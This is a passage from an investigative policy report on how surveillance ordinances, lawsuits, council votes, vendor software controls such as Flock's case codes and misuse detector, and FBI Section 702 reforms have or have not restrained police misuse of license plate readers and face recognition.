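Public opinion sometimes restrained police without a ban. According to Stanley, Chicago and Detroit both invested in live face recognition but never turned it on once they realized how much opposition it would cause. Two of three smaller places that had bought such cameras also quickly backed away. Officials made these decisions in public view, before the systems were in use, but a detective who sends one photograph to a friend in the next town faces no similar restraint.

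The agencies that run the searches could provide a much better test of whether police obey bans. If a fusion center logs face recognition requests, its records would show how many came from each police department before and after the department's city passed a ban. Departments in the same region without a ban would provide a comparison, in case requests were rising or falling everywhere. The log would miss searches done as favors in places such as Leander or through private networks such as Project NOLA. But it would include departments that obeyed a ban as well as those that didn't, so it would finally show whether any department's requests fell to zero.

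## What follows a violation: courts and councils

San Francisco's police agreed that their five requests for outside face recognition searches broke the law, and the city imposed no consequences on the department. The surveillance ordinances provide remedies, but someone outside the police usually has to sue or persuade a council majority to act.

### Thirty days to correct it

In San Francisco, a person affected by a violation must first describe it to the city in writing. If the city doesn't correct it within 30 days, the person can sue, and the city pays the legal costs of a plaintiff who wins. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, from the news site 48 Hills (2025), quotes the clause on violations that the department has not corrected in that time.

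A department that corrects a violation in time therefore owes nothing. That is reasonable for a missing use policy, which the department can still write, but nobody can undo a license plate search. After a complaint about outside searches, the department can turn off the access, and it probably owes nothing for the searches already run. The 30 days also start only when somebody complains, and few drivers ever learn of a search.

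Repayment of legal costs matters because a driver whose plate an officer looked up has usually lost no money, so a lawyer has little reason to take the case for a share of the damages. Without repayment, only groups that can afford to lose money on a lawsuit would sue.

Oakland's ordinance uses workplace discipline instead of criminal penalties, which leaves the decision with the department that broke the rule. The public may never learn what the department decided, as with San Francisco's five searches.

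### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

In October 2020, protesters sued San Francisco because police had watched live video of demonstrations over the killing of George Floyd through a camera network the police did not own, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*. A business group in Union Square ran the cameras. In *Williams v. CCSF* (2021), the City and County of San Francisco pointed out that the police had already obtained access to the network for the 2019 Pride Parade, just before the ordinance took effect. It argued that departments could keep using any technology they already had until the Board of Supervisors approved a policy for it. The protesters lost both the case and their appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

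If courts accept that argument, a department without a policy has no limits that a protester could ask a judge to enforce.

Secure Justice, Brian Hofer's group, sued over the missing policies after sending the city written notice in June 2023. Fourteen months after the notice, despite the 30-day deadline, 22 of the police department's older tools still had no approved policy. The group began its legal action in July 2024 and, according to 48 Hills, alleged 42 failures to give the notice that the law requires. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that the group also accused the police of getting around the face recognition ban more often than they had admitted. The case was still going in the fall of 2025, more than two years after the notice.

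Secure Justice can easily prove that the policies are late, because the ordinance set a deadline in 2019. But the ordinance lets departments keep using older tools in the meantime. Even if the group wins on the missed deadline, the court may order the police to submit policies without ordering them to stop using any tools.

In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal costs to people who win these cases. Dorsey called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous" and said that baseless suits had already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also accused Hofer, whom he described as an author of the law, of standing to profit from suing under it. His concern about a conflict of interest is fair, but the clause awards costs only to plaintiffs who win, so a baseless suit earns nothing. The protesters in the Union Square case lost.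 Ending the awards would mostly deter people with good cases and little money.

EFF, which had backed the protesters' suit, argues that officials whose job is to hold other officials to the law rarely have enough resources to do it. San Francisco, for example, has one full-time employee administering the ordinance. The city attorney also represents the police in court, so enforcing the ordinance against them would mean acting against a client. Dorsey's bill was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*.

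### Voters loosen the law

In March 2024, nine months after Secure Justice's notice, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E. The San Francisco Controller's Office lists what it changed for the police:

- They can use body cameras without an approved policy.
- They can install public surveillance cameras with only the police chief's authorization.
- They can fly drones in vehicle pursuits, and may run face recognition on the video.
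- They can try out any new tool for a year before submitting a policy, then keep using it until the board votes.

Supporters wanted to cut police paperwork so that officers could use such tools more efficiently. Mayor London Breed had publicly complained about parts of the ordinance. There is a good deal of truth to the complaint, since the city's own auditors found the law burdensome and thought it wasted effort on low-risk devices such as the park visitor counter.

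Proposition E did not fix that. It reduced scrutiny of drones that can recognize faces but still required the full process for the park counter. A city that mainly wanted to save staff time would have done the opposite and hired more than one person to run the system. The ordinance had not taken older tools away from officers, who kept using them without policies. Its strongest effect on police work was to delay new tools. That could matter in an emergency, but the ordinance already had an emergency exception.

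Also in 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed an ordinance covering police use of cameras that the city doesn't own. The ordinance applied retroactively to February 6 of that year and authorized any use since then that had followed the policy. Its lead sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had also sponsored the 2019 law, so it doesn't appear to have been meant to weaken oversight. Still, a legislature that can authorize past conduct can erase a violation without holding anyone accountable.

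In 2026 the supervisors also considered cutting back audits. A bill of more than 350 pages to clean up the city's codes would have the controller audit compliance every five years instead of every year. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the ordinance, objected that before an auditor arrived, departments could lawfully erase surveillance data and the time limits for lawsuits could run out. The delay was already long, since the audit published in October 2025 examined annual reports from 2022 and 2023.

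### Oakland settles, and Hofer sues again

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of opposition to a surveillance center the city planned in 2013. The center would have combined plate readers, face recognition and more than 700 cameras. The council scaled the plan back to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it made the commission permanent, with nine volunteer members. The commission can only make recommendations, but the council has acted on some of them, adopting its policy requiring warrants for stingrays and ending an agreement with ICE that the commission had uncovered, according to The Oaklandside.

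The commission had much less success with plate readers. Hofer, then its chair, asked the police for records in 2019. They told him to file a public records request like anyone else, and then did not hand over everything. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years because the police had not produced the annual audits. A council committee declined to suspend them and ordered the police to supply the documents. In August the police admitted that they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018 and had kept scans for two years, although their policy set a limit of six months. According to Hofer, the records showed that the FBI had access well beyond what the policy allowed.

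The committee did not stop the program after those findings, and in September Hofer sued the city for himself and Secure Justice. He wanted the missing records and the deletion of scans older than six months. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed missteps and misunderstandings and did not think departments were deliberately obstructing the commission. He may be right, but the commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own to find out. Hofer concluded that the model might not work at all without an inspector general.

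Oakland settled in 2024 and promised the police would follow a revised order on plate readers. In November 2025 Hofer and Secure Justice sued again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports their allegation that the city had broken the revised order "from the first day it went into effect". They say the system's logs contain millions of searches by outside agencies, including federal and out-of-state ones, and they want the court to bar the city from using plate readers.

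These are one side's claims, but a judge could check the claims about sharing against the search logs. The settlement took about three years to reach and, if the new allegations are true, changed little. It also left a private group to check whether the city kept its promise and to pay for another lawsuit if it didn't.

A month after the second suit, the council voted 7–1 to keep using nearly 300 cameras under a $2.25 million contract with Flock. But the city still had not executed the contract in August 2026, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The network has grown considerably since the commission recommended suspending it. In 2021 Oakland had 35 readers, all on police cars.

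The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission still meets, but its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June lists five commissioners, down from seven in April. Five is the quorum, so if that list is complete, one absence would stop a meeting. In April the commission endorsed police reports on several tools, including phone extraction and gunshot detection. The police agreed to add a line to one report stating that they had identified no violations. The June agenda included the plate reader report for 2025 and a revised plate reader policy.

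The state can also sue over violations of its own law, without depending on a resident to notice a search or find a lawyer. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued El Cajon, a city east of San Diego, for sharing license plate data with out-of-state agencies. El Cajon disputed his reading of SB 34, whereas the San Francisco police blamed a setting they had not known about.

### San Diego's exemptions

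San Diego's 2022 ordinance requires a privacy advisory board to review each surveillance tool and the council to approve it, with an annual review afterward. Before the ordinance passed, the council voted 5–4 to exempt officers on federal task forces. The police chief, David Nisleit, had cited 16 nondisclosure agreements with the FBI and said the ordinance would force him to pull officers off the task forces, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), a group that campaigns against federal power.

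The conflict was real, since a department can't publish a report on a tool it has promised to keep secret. But the exemption covers the officers, not just the secret tools. A narrower exemption could have kept only the secret details confidential, as San Francisco's auditors later suggested for their city's exempt offices.

The council amended the law in January 2024 by 6–2. Axios (2024) reported that the city had counted more than 300 items that needed review, including key-card systems that applied only to employees. The case against the paperwork was strong here, since at five items a month the council would have needed five years to review them all. Even the civil liberties groups opposing the amendments agreed that some of the items weren't surveillance technology, though they objected to exempting others.

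That December, three residents sued the city. They allege that police put up cameras with plate readers at locations not listed in the approved use policy, including for the 2024 Pride Parade (KPBS, 2024). Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom's *Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* seeks damages as well as a court order. The rule on camera locations is as easy to check as New York's rule on who may fly drones, because a camera's location is either in the policy or not.

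### Why San Diego ended its contract

In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board told the city council that both Flock and the police were violating the ordinance (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). It recommended halting use of the plate readers until the police corrected their annual report. A week later a council committee voted unanimously to set the recommendation aside, 10News reported. In December the full council voted 5–3 to keep the readers, according to the Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025).

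Opposition kept growing anyway. In June 2026 four council members tried to cut the $2 million-a-year camera contract from the budget and fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego. In October Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras the year before, came out against them.

Then news broke that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer had allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. Two more members dropped their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. On November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its approval of the readers, and 5–2 to withdraw its approval of the streetlight cameras, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

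The police deny that this use broke any rule. They said that their policy wasn't limited to criminal cases, and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations, each about a specific allegation. The council had kept the program after its own board reported violations, but ended it over a use that the police say was allowed. A council with enough votes can withdraw its approval without proving a violation, and a story about police tracking a victim changed votes that a memo about an annual report had not.

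The incident probably didn't decide the matter by itself, since opponents seem to have already had five of the nine votes with Whitburn's switch. The ordinance helped by requiring a yearly vote, so opponents who lost in December 2025 were sure of another chance within a year, and the council president could move the item up from December. Members also renewed dozens of other police tools in the same review, so they could drop one without rejecting the rest.

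San Diego's vote took effect much faster than anything a court had ordered in Oakland or San Francisco. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The city was working with Flock to delete all data that police hadn't already saved as evidence, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees, campaigned for the vote and republished the article from the San Diego Union-Tribune. San Diego seems to be the largest American city to have switched off a network of fixed plate readers.

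But cancellation also ends the proper uses. Footage from San Diego's first streetlight cameras helped police investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant and helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. Cancellation also may not last. The city shut that network down in 2020 and approved cameras on its streetlights again in 2023.

### How the outcomes compare

| Outcome | Example | Time it took | Effect on the police |
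|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Oakland's settlement | About three years from the lawsuit | They had to follow a revised order, which Secure Justice says they broke at once |
| Penalty | No fine or reported discipline in the San Francisco, Oakland or San Diego cases | | |
| Loosened rule | San Francisco's Proposition E | Nine months from Secure Justice's notice | They could use more tools with less review |
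| Cancelled contract | San Diego | A year from the privacy board's finding | They lost the plate readers |

The lack of penalties matters most for individual officers. A lawsuit or cancelled contract hurts the city, and losing a camera network affects careful and careless officers alike, so an officer deciding whether to run a forbidden search has little reason to consider these consequences.

Proposition E changed San Francisco's law in the police department's favor while Secure Justice was still preparing its case, which shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits. The nine months are a coincidence, since the measure was not a response to the group and voters had other reasons to support it.

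Other places corrected their programs and kept them. San Jose's council voted unanimously in March 2026 to scale back its plate reader system (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026). Alameda County, which includes Oakland and Berkeley, extended its Flock contract by a 3–2 vote that June (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). San Francisco kept its cameras under new rules it announced in September, though Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, noted that similar existing laws had not prevented questionable searches. San Francisco's contract is up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026). The renewal gives the police a stronger reason to follow the new rules than any penalty in the ordinance does.

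A council that cancels a contract still depends on the vendor to carry out its decision. In August 2026, residents of El Cerrito, California, were demanding that Flock remove its cameras, which it had not done by the deadline (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*).

### Purchases that review changed

Councils have more power before they buy a tool, because refusing it then disrupts nothing. On May 7, 2026, Berkeley's council took up the Flock package that the city's Police Accountability Board had asked it to delay. The council ordered open bidding for every part, in consultation with the board. It also sent one part, access to live video from private cameras, to a committee for review.

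The committee asked for 11 changes, and the police rewrote their draft policies. City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026) sets out the revisions that went to the council in June. One revision concerns software that would search many police databases at once, including plate reader data. Twice a year, auditors would have to check a sample of searches to verify that each had a valid case or incident number. Typing "investigation" was enough to pass Berkeley's 2025 plate reader audit, but it would not be enough under the revised policy.

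The draft policy on private cameras also lists police misconduct investigations among its purposes. San Diego's police and council disagreed about whether such investigations were a proper use of plate readers, and Berkeley's council can settle that question for its cameras before anyone uses them.

The ordinance helped by requiring the police to publish a policy for each tool and get it approved, which gave the committee a text to change. But Flock was already so controversial in the Bay Area that the council might have hesitated without the ordinance. Oakland's commission also changed a police document in April. The police had put a request to switch to a new vendor's records search system into an annual report, and the commission struck out the request and recommended that any new vendor have to comply with the existing policy.

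Berkeley's draft would let officers watch a private camera live only during an active incident, and only after entering the incident number in the system's log. The city had not yet chosen a vendor, so it was unclear whether the software would block the video without a number or show it anyway and leave the blank field for an auditor to find.

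## What changes when the system itself enforces the rule

Flock has settled for its plate readers the question that Berkeley left open for its video cameras. By the end of 2026, Flock's software is supposed to refuse any police search that lacks a case code, unless the officer declares an emergency. The FBI made a similar change in 2021 to its software for searching foreign intelligence data. Both changes make it possible to compare how often users broke the rules before and after, but only the FBI has measured this.

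### How Flock's controls work

Flock's contracts limit police to "bona fide investigations", but for years officers could run a search by typing a plate number and a word or two. A group campaigning against the cameras in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the local police logs and found that fewer than 3 percent of searches were linked to a criminal case, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

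Flock first tried to screen the reasons officers typed for their searches. In June 2025 it announced a tool to block searches for forbidden purposes, such as abortion investigations that reached into Illinois. Officers soon found that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026).

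A later version checks the reason given for a search. If the reason is associated with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out the cameras of any agency that has the filter on. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) explains that the filter is automatic in states with clear laws against such searches, while elsewhere an agency's administrator has to turn it on. Flock does not log blocked searches, so if an officer tries again with a different reason, an auditor will see only the second attempt.

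In December 2025 Flock added a menu from which officers must choose at least one type of offense before a search will run, according to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025). Anyone who chooses "Other" must type an explanation. Administrators decide which types appear unless the law requires all of them. The menu makes a log easier to sort, but it doesn't make it harder for an officer to give a false reason.

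A case number is more useful because it points to a file that someone else can open. Starting in July 2025, Flock let agencies require one. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that, under the new mandate, officers will enter a code from their department's own records system before each search. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, has not said whether the software will check that the case exists or relates to the car.

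Audit Assistance, which Flock launched in April 2026, continuously monitors the searches officers run rather than the reasons they give for them. It alerts administrators to patterns outside the agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). These include repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and searches for one plate under several case numbers.

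On August 13, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced that case codes and Audit Assistance would both become mandatory. It also added a lockout for officers whose searches look abnormal and a filter that lets a city choose which offenses outside agencies may search its cameras for.

| Control | What the software does | Who can override or adjust it |
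|---|---|---|
| Case code | Refuses a search without one | The officer, by declaring an emergency, which the software flags for an administrator |
| Audit Assistance | Flags unusual searches | The agency's administrator, who decides whether a flag matters |
| Lockout | Suspends the user's access | The agency's administrator, who can restore it |
| Offense filter for sharing | Blocks outside searches for offenses the city has not allowed | The city's administrator sets the list, and the outside officer states the offense |
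| Filter for immigration and reproductive care | Leaves out cameras of agencies that use the filter | The agency's administrator, except in states where it is automatic |

In every row, enforcement ultimately depends on an administrator or on the officer's own word. Researchers who study front-line discretion predicted roughly this, that software would move decisions to administrators and emergency overrides.

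Flock also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, which limits misuse without depending on anyone's honesty. An officer can't reconstruct a month of somebody's movements if the system deletes records after a week. But existing customers keep their current periods, and a city can choose a longer one. A shorter period also wouldn't do much to stop an officer who checks an ex-partner's location every night.

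### How far the rollout has got

Adoption was slow while the controls were optional. About one in four agencies had turned on Audit Assistance when the Post published its investigation on August 4, and Langley put the figure at more than a third nine days later. The company has about 7,000 law enforcement customers, so more than 4,000 still had to adopt it by the end of the year. That deadline has not passed, so the effects of the mandatory versions are not yet known.

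The lockout is the least settled of the controls. Langley's announcement promised it without giving a date, while The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* described it as something the company was still considering. It could well be the most useful control. In the hospital trial, a same-night email to staff who had opened a patient's record without permission nearly ended repeat violations. An immediate suspension would show an officer even more clearly that someone had noticed, and it would block the next search even if the warning alone didn't deter them.

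### What the detector found in Georgia

Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in the summer of 2026, and authorities arrested them for allegedly using license plate readers for purposes unrelated to police work. Flock Safety called this the first publicly confirmed case in which its misuse detector had helped, in the press release *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026). But the company also credited an internal audit by the Albany police, so it's unclear whether the software detected the searches first or helped document them afterwards.

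In August the Bibb County sheriff's office arrested three former deputies accused of tracking people they had personal relationships with, and the sheriff credited Audit Assistance with uncovering the searches, according to Kantra (2026), in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*. Savannah's police department also said it had learned of misuse through Flock's audit function. It fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and family and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The last accusation resembles the favors found in San Francisco's logs.

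WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reported that 40 or more Georgia officers had been arrested or investigated by November.

### Individual officers across the country

The most careful national count is from the Post, which used police and court records to identify at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases, and competitors' products in the rest.

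One of the 50 was the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. He had told his former girlfriend that he looked up her car once and would never do it again. The logs contained roughly 600 searches for her plate and her teenage daughter's. He searched for her car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. She learned the total from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. A judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence of current stalking. State investigators arrested the chief three months later, and he died before trial.

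Those searches were all in the log. An auditor who sorted it by plate would have found them within minutes, but that auditor would have worked for the chief.

Other accusations involve far more searches. A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for his former girlfriend and her acquaintances, according to the Institute for Justice. His department then disabled all its Flock cameras. A sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy after determining that he had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. The firing came after a reporter asked about him.

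Victims have found cases that departments missed. A Milwaukee officer repeatedly searched two license plates and logged each search as "investigation", and the case came to light when one of the victims looked herself up on Have I Been Flocked, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*.

That route is now much narrower for drivers, because network audits no longer include plate numbers. Flock removed them in December 2025, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Four months later, Flock launched a detector that gives police a better way to find misuse, but its alerts go only to them.

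Officers caught stalking can face real penalties, unlike the departments in the San Francisco, Oakland and San Diego disputes. A former California deputy received six years in prison after a jury convicted him on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data. A Florida officer got five years' probation and a $618 fine. But an Idaho sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day resigned and was not charged. He said he had been testing the system's reliability, and the state attorney general said Idaho has no separate crime of misusing a plate reader. At least eight states, including Georgia, have one.

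### Why more cases don't give a rate

In April 2026, an Institute for Justice review of media reports found at least 14 recent cases of officers allegedly using plate readers to stalk people. By August, the Post had found 26 cases of misuse for romantic reasons, and within about ten days it had confirmed more than a dozen further cases of misuse of all kinds. The Institute for Justice's database, with entries through September, listed 197 incidents. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes wrongful stops, camera errors and officers who looked up their own cars.

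Officers probably didn't start misusing the system more often in the summer of 2026, or at least the cases don't show it. Many of the searches that came to light were months or years old. Misuse had instead become more likely to be noticed.

Known cases of misuse can rise because more officers get caught, even if no more of them misuse the system. If 1,000 officers misuse it and the share caught rises from 2 to 10 percent, known cases rise from 20 to 100. Audit Assistance raised that share at the agencies that used it, but so did reporters who asked for logs, victims who heard about Have I Been Flocked, and chiefs who ordered audits after reading about Albany. An officer in Itasca, Illinois, lost their job after a news organization requested records about misuse. State law matters too, since the same search may lead to an arrest in Georgia and a quiet resignation in Idaho.

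Flock's figures have the same weakness. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) describes publicly reported misuse as rare among more than 140,000 monthly users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told the Post that the number was "infinitesimally small". The ACLU objects that nobody knows whether the company's tools catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent.

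Applied to the 46 Flock cases in the Post's count, those two percentages imply about 48 violators or about 920. That is one user in 2,900 or one in 150. Even the higher figure would leave the great majority of officers innocent, so Flock is right about that much unless the share caught is well below 5 percent. But one officer in 150 would put a violator in most large departments. (The comparison is loose, since the cases span several years and the 140,000 are current users.)

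Some departments that looked closely found several violators at once. In Georgia, the Institute for Justice lists eight suspended officers in DeKalb County and three employees who resigned during an audit in Coweta County. A database of abuse leaves out departments whose audits found no violators, so these cases can't be treated as typical. In Niceville, Florida, an officer fired over 192 improper searches claimed that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system, while the chief said an audit had found only one person out of compliance.

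The mandate could produce a better estimate of the violation rate. Agencies that turned on Audit Assistance voluntarily may be unusually well run, or may have already suspected someone. The thousands that must turn it on by the end of 2026 include the rest. If Flock ran the detector on each of those agencies' logs for the previous year and published the number of flags and how many proved to be violations, the results would give a minimum violation rate for ordinary departments. An independent evaluator could then compare a random sample of users' searches with case files and count the violations the detector missed.

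### How officers could get past the new controls

An officer who wants to look up an ex-wife under the new rules will need a case number. Detectives have many case numbers, and one from any open case will work if the software checks only that the number is genuine. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* noted that it was unclear how the system would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

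Requiring a case number still helps, because a supervisor can check the number but not a reason like "investigation." It does little in a department that never opens the case files. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends that supervisors compare stated reasons with case records at random times and pay special attention to plates belonging to relatives and former partners. He told Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that the certainty of review deters officers more than the severity of the penalty.

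People can also get around the system's controls by having a colleague run searches for them. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorized searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. A detector that checks each user's searches for odd patterns would have trouble catching this kind of help, since one search for each of several friends forms no pattern.

In some towns, the police chief receives the alerts, and chiefs were among those fired or charged in the Post's cases. Flock's software could lock out a chief and then send the alert to that same chief for review. Langley told the Post he hoped that mayors and city managers would take a more active role or bring in outside agencies. A city could require that alerts about the chief go to somebody else, but it would have to think of this itself. Even a separate investigator doesn't fully solve the problem.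 In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock with misusing it too.

Flock won't disclose which searches its tool treats as abnormal. Its officials say the details would help bad actors avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves a council unable to tell what the tool misses. If the tool compares searches with the agency's typical usage, it may not flag misuse that is common there, such as searches that half the officers run as favors for federal agents. An evaluator bound to secrecy could test for this by adding invented searches of known types to a log and counting how many the tool flags.

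Restricting the reasons for a search is a weaker control than restricting which accounts can search. When Flock removed nationwide sharing in California, an officer in Texas could no longer search San Francisco's cameras, whatever reason the officer gave. The new offense filter lets that officer search them if the city shares with the officer's agency and the officer picks "stolen vehicle" from the menu.

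### Whether a company should be setting the rules

Langley had long resisted mandating any of this. "No one elected me the police chief of America," he told Forbes in 2025. After the August announcement, he said he had hoped state and local lawmakers would require the optional features, but they hadn't. He now agrees with civil liberties groups that police should need an active case number to search. He has also asked states to require audits and tools that detect unusual behavior for all police technology, and to impose harsher penalties for abuse, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*.

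Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, called the case number requirement a "welcome change" but saw no reason why Flock had not designed the system that way from the start. He wants the law to require it instead of leaving it to one company. He also advises departments to keep human audits until there is evidence that Audit Assistance works as Flock says.

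In *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that nothing stops Flock from reversing course if police move to a competitor. EFF would go further and require officers to get a warrant before searching past plate data for a particular vehicle, leaving the decision to a judge. Flock says it isn't able to mandate a warrant, and some police say getting one would slow them down in urgent cases.

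Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and hired Axon, a competing police technology company, with new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The city kept its own rules when it switched, but lost Flock's controls. A state law would cover both companies. The Policing Project counts thirteen states that already require police to audit plate reader searches.

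Flock can also loosen a control without a vote. A Flock setting opened Mountain View's cameras to hundreds of agencies without the police knowing. A city can protect itself by writing the controls into its contract and use policy, so that switching one off is a breach.

### The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The data also includes Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search part of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. As with plate readers, a forbidden search looks the same on screen as a permitted one.

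The FBI broke this rule on a large scale. In one case an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a connection to justify a search.

The bureau changed its systems and procedures over about a year:

- From mid-2021, staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. Previously the system included it unless they opted out.
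- Also from mid-2021, an FBI attorney had to approve any batch search of 100 or more terms.
- From the fall of 2021, staff had to write a reason specific to the case before they could read what a search for an American had found. Before that they could pick a ready-made reason.
- From early 2022, searches on sensitive subjects such as elected officials and journalists needed senior approval, in some cases from the deputy director.

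The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches for Americans. Each count covers December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

Measuring from the 2021 peak exaggerates the fall in searches, because early that year the FBI ran batch searches with about 1.9 million terms to look for potential victims of foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. The year 2020 is a fairer starting point, and searches fell by 86 percent from then to 2022.

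The counting rules also changed. The FBI used to count every search, including repeats, but later began counting each distinct term once. For 2022, the old method gives 204,090 searches and the new one gives 119,383, so part of the drop from the old figure for 2021, about 3.4 million, to the new figure for 2022 comes from the change in method. The table uses the new method throughout, and the old one gives nearly the same drop from 2020 to 2022, about 85 percent.

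Compliance improved too. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 percent of the searches they examined from before the changes met the rules, as did 96 percent of those from after. If those rates held for all searches, improper ones fell from roughly 150,000 in 2020 to under 5,000 in 2022. Most of that decline came from fewer searches, and the rest from better compliance.

### Software, training and approval

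The change in the default setting is the most likely cause of the drop in volume. Under the old setting, agents could search Section 702 data by accident while looking for something else. Changing the default ended those accidents without requiring agents to learn a rule or resist temptation. An agent who wanted to look up an ex-wife could still do so by opting in.

The effect of the system changes can't be cleanly separated from that of other reforms at the time, though. In late 2021 the Justice Department issued new guidance on what counts as a proper search, and the FBI required training and cut off access for people who didn't complete it. Those steps probably account for some of the improvement in compliance, because many earlier violations came from staff misunderstanding the standard. Having to write down a reason may have helped in a similar way, by making people stop and think and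 by giving auditors something to check. The FBI's tougher discipline for careless searches came in 2023, too late to explain the figures for 2022.

The last large drop, from 57,094 to 5,518, came in the year Congress required a supervisor or attorney to approve nearly every search for an American in advance. This requirement resembles the Seattle police unit's check of each request for a tracking device, and it seems to be about as strong a deterrent. Agents may have skipped some useful searches because they decided approval wasn't worth the trouble, but the counts can't show how many.

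The FBI also had oversight that most police departments lack. Justice Department lawyers outside the bureau reviewed its searches, and a special court had to approve its procedures every year. Albany's police have a better detector than the FBI had in 2021, but no court reviews the results.

In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI no longer ran improper searches for Americans as widely as it had a few years earlier. The inspector general also described an FBI tool that let staff filter a foreign target's communications by the other people in them, and so pull up a particular American's messages. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that this was a search under the rules, but the FBI had not been recording it as one. The 5,518 searches reported for 2024 therefore probably leave out searches made with the filter.

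## The same kind of rule in federal agencies

Justice Department lawyers and a special court check how the FBI searches foreign intelligence data. Most other federal AI has no such reviewers, even though federal officers can detain people for deportation, a power no city has. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases and found that federal agencies use AI mostly for surveillance and enforcement, while cities use it mostly to run services.

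### Agencies that did not know what their staff used

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), 14 of them used face recognition in criminal investigations. All 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, and only one knew which outside systems its staff were using. FEDweek, a news site for federal employees, identified that agency as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

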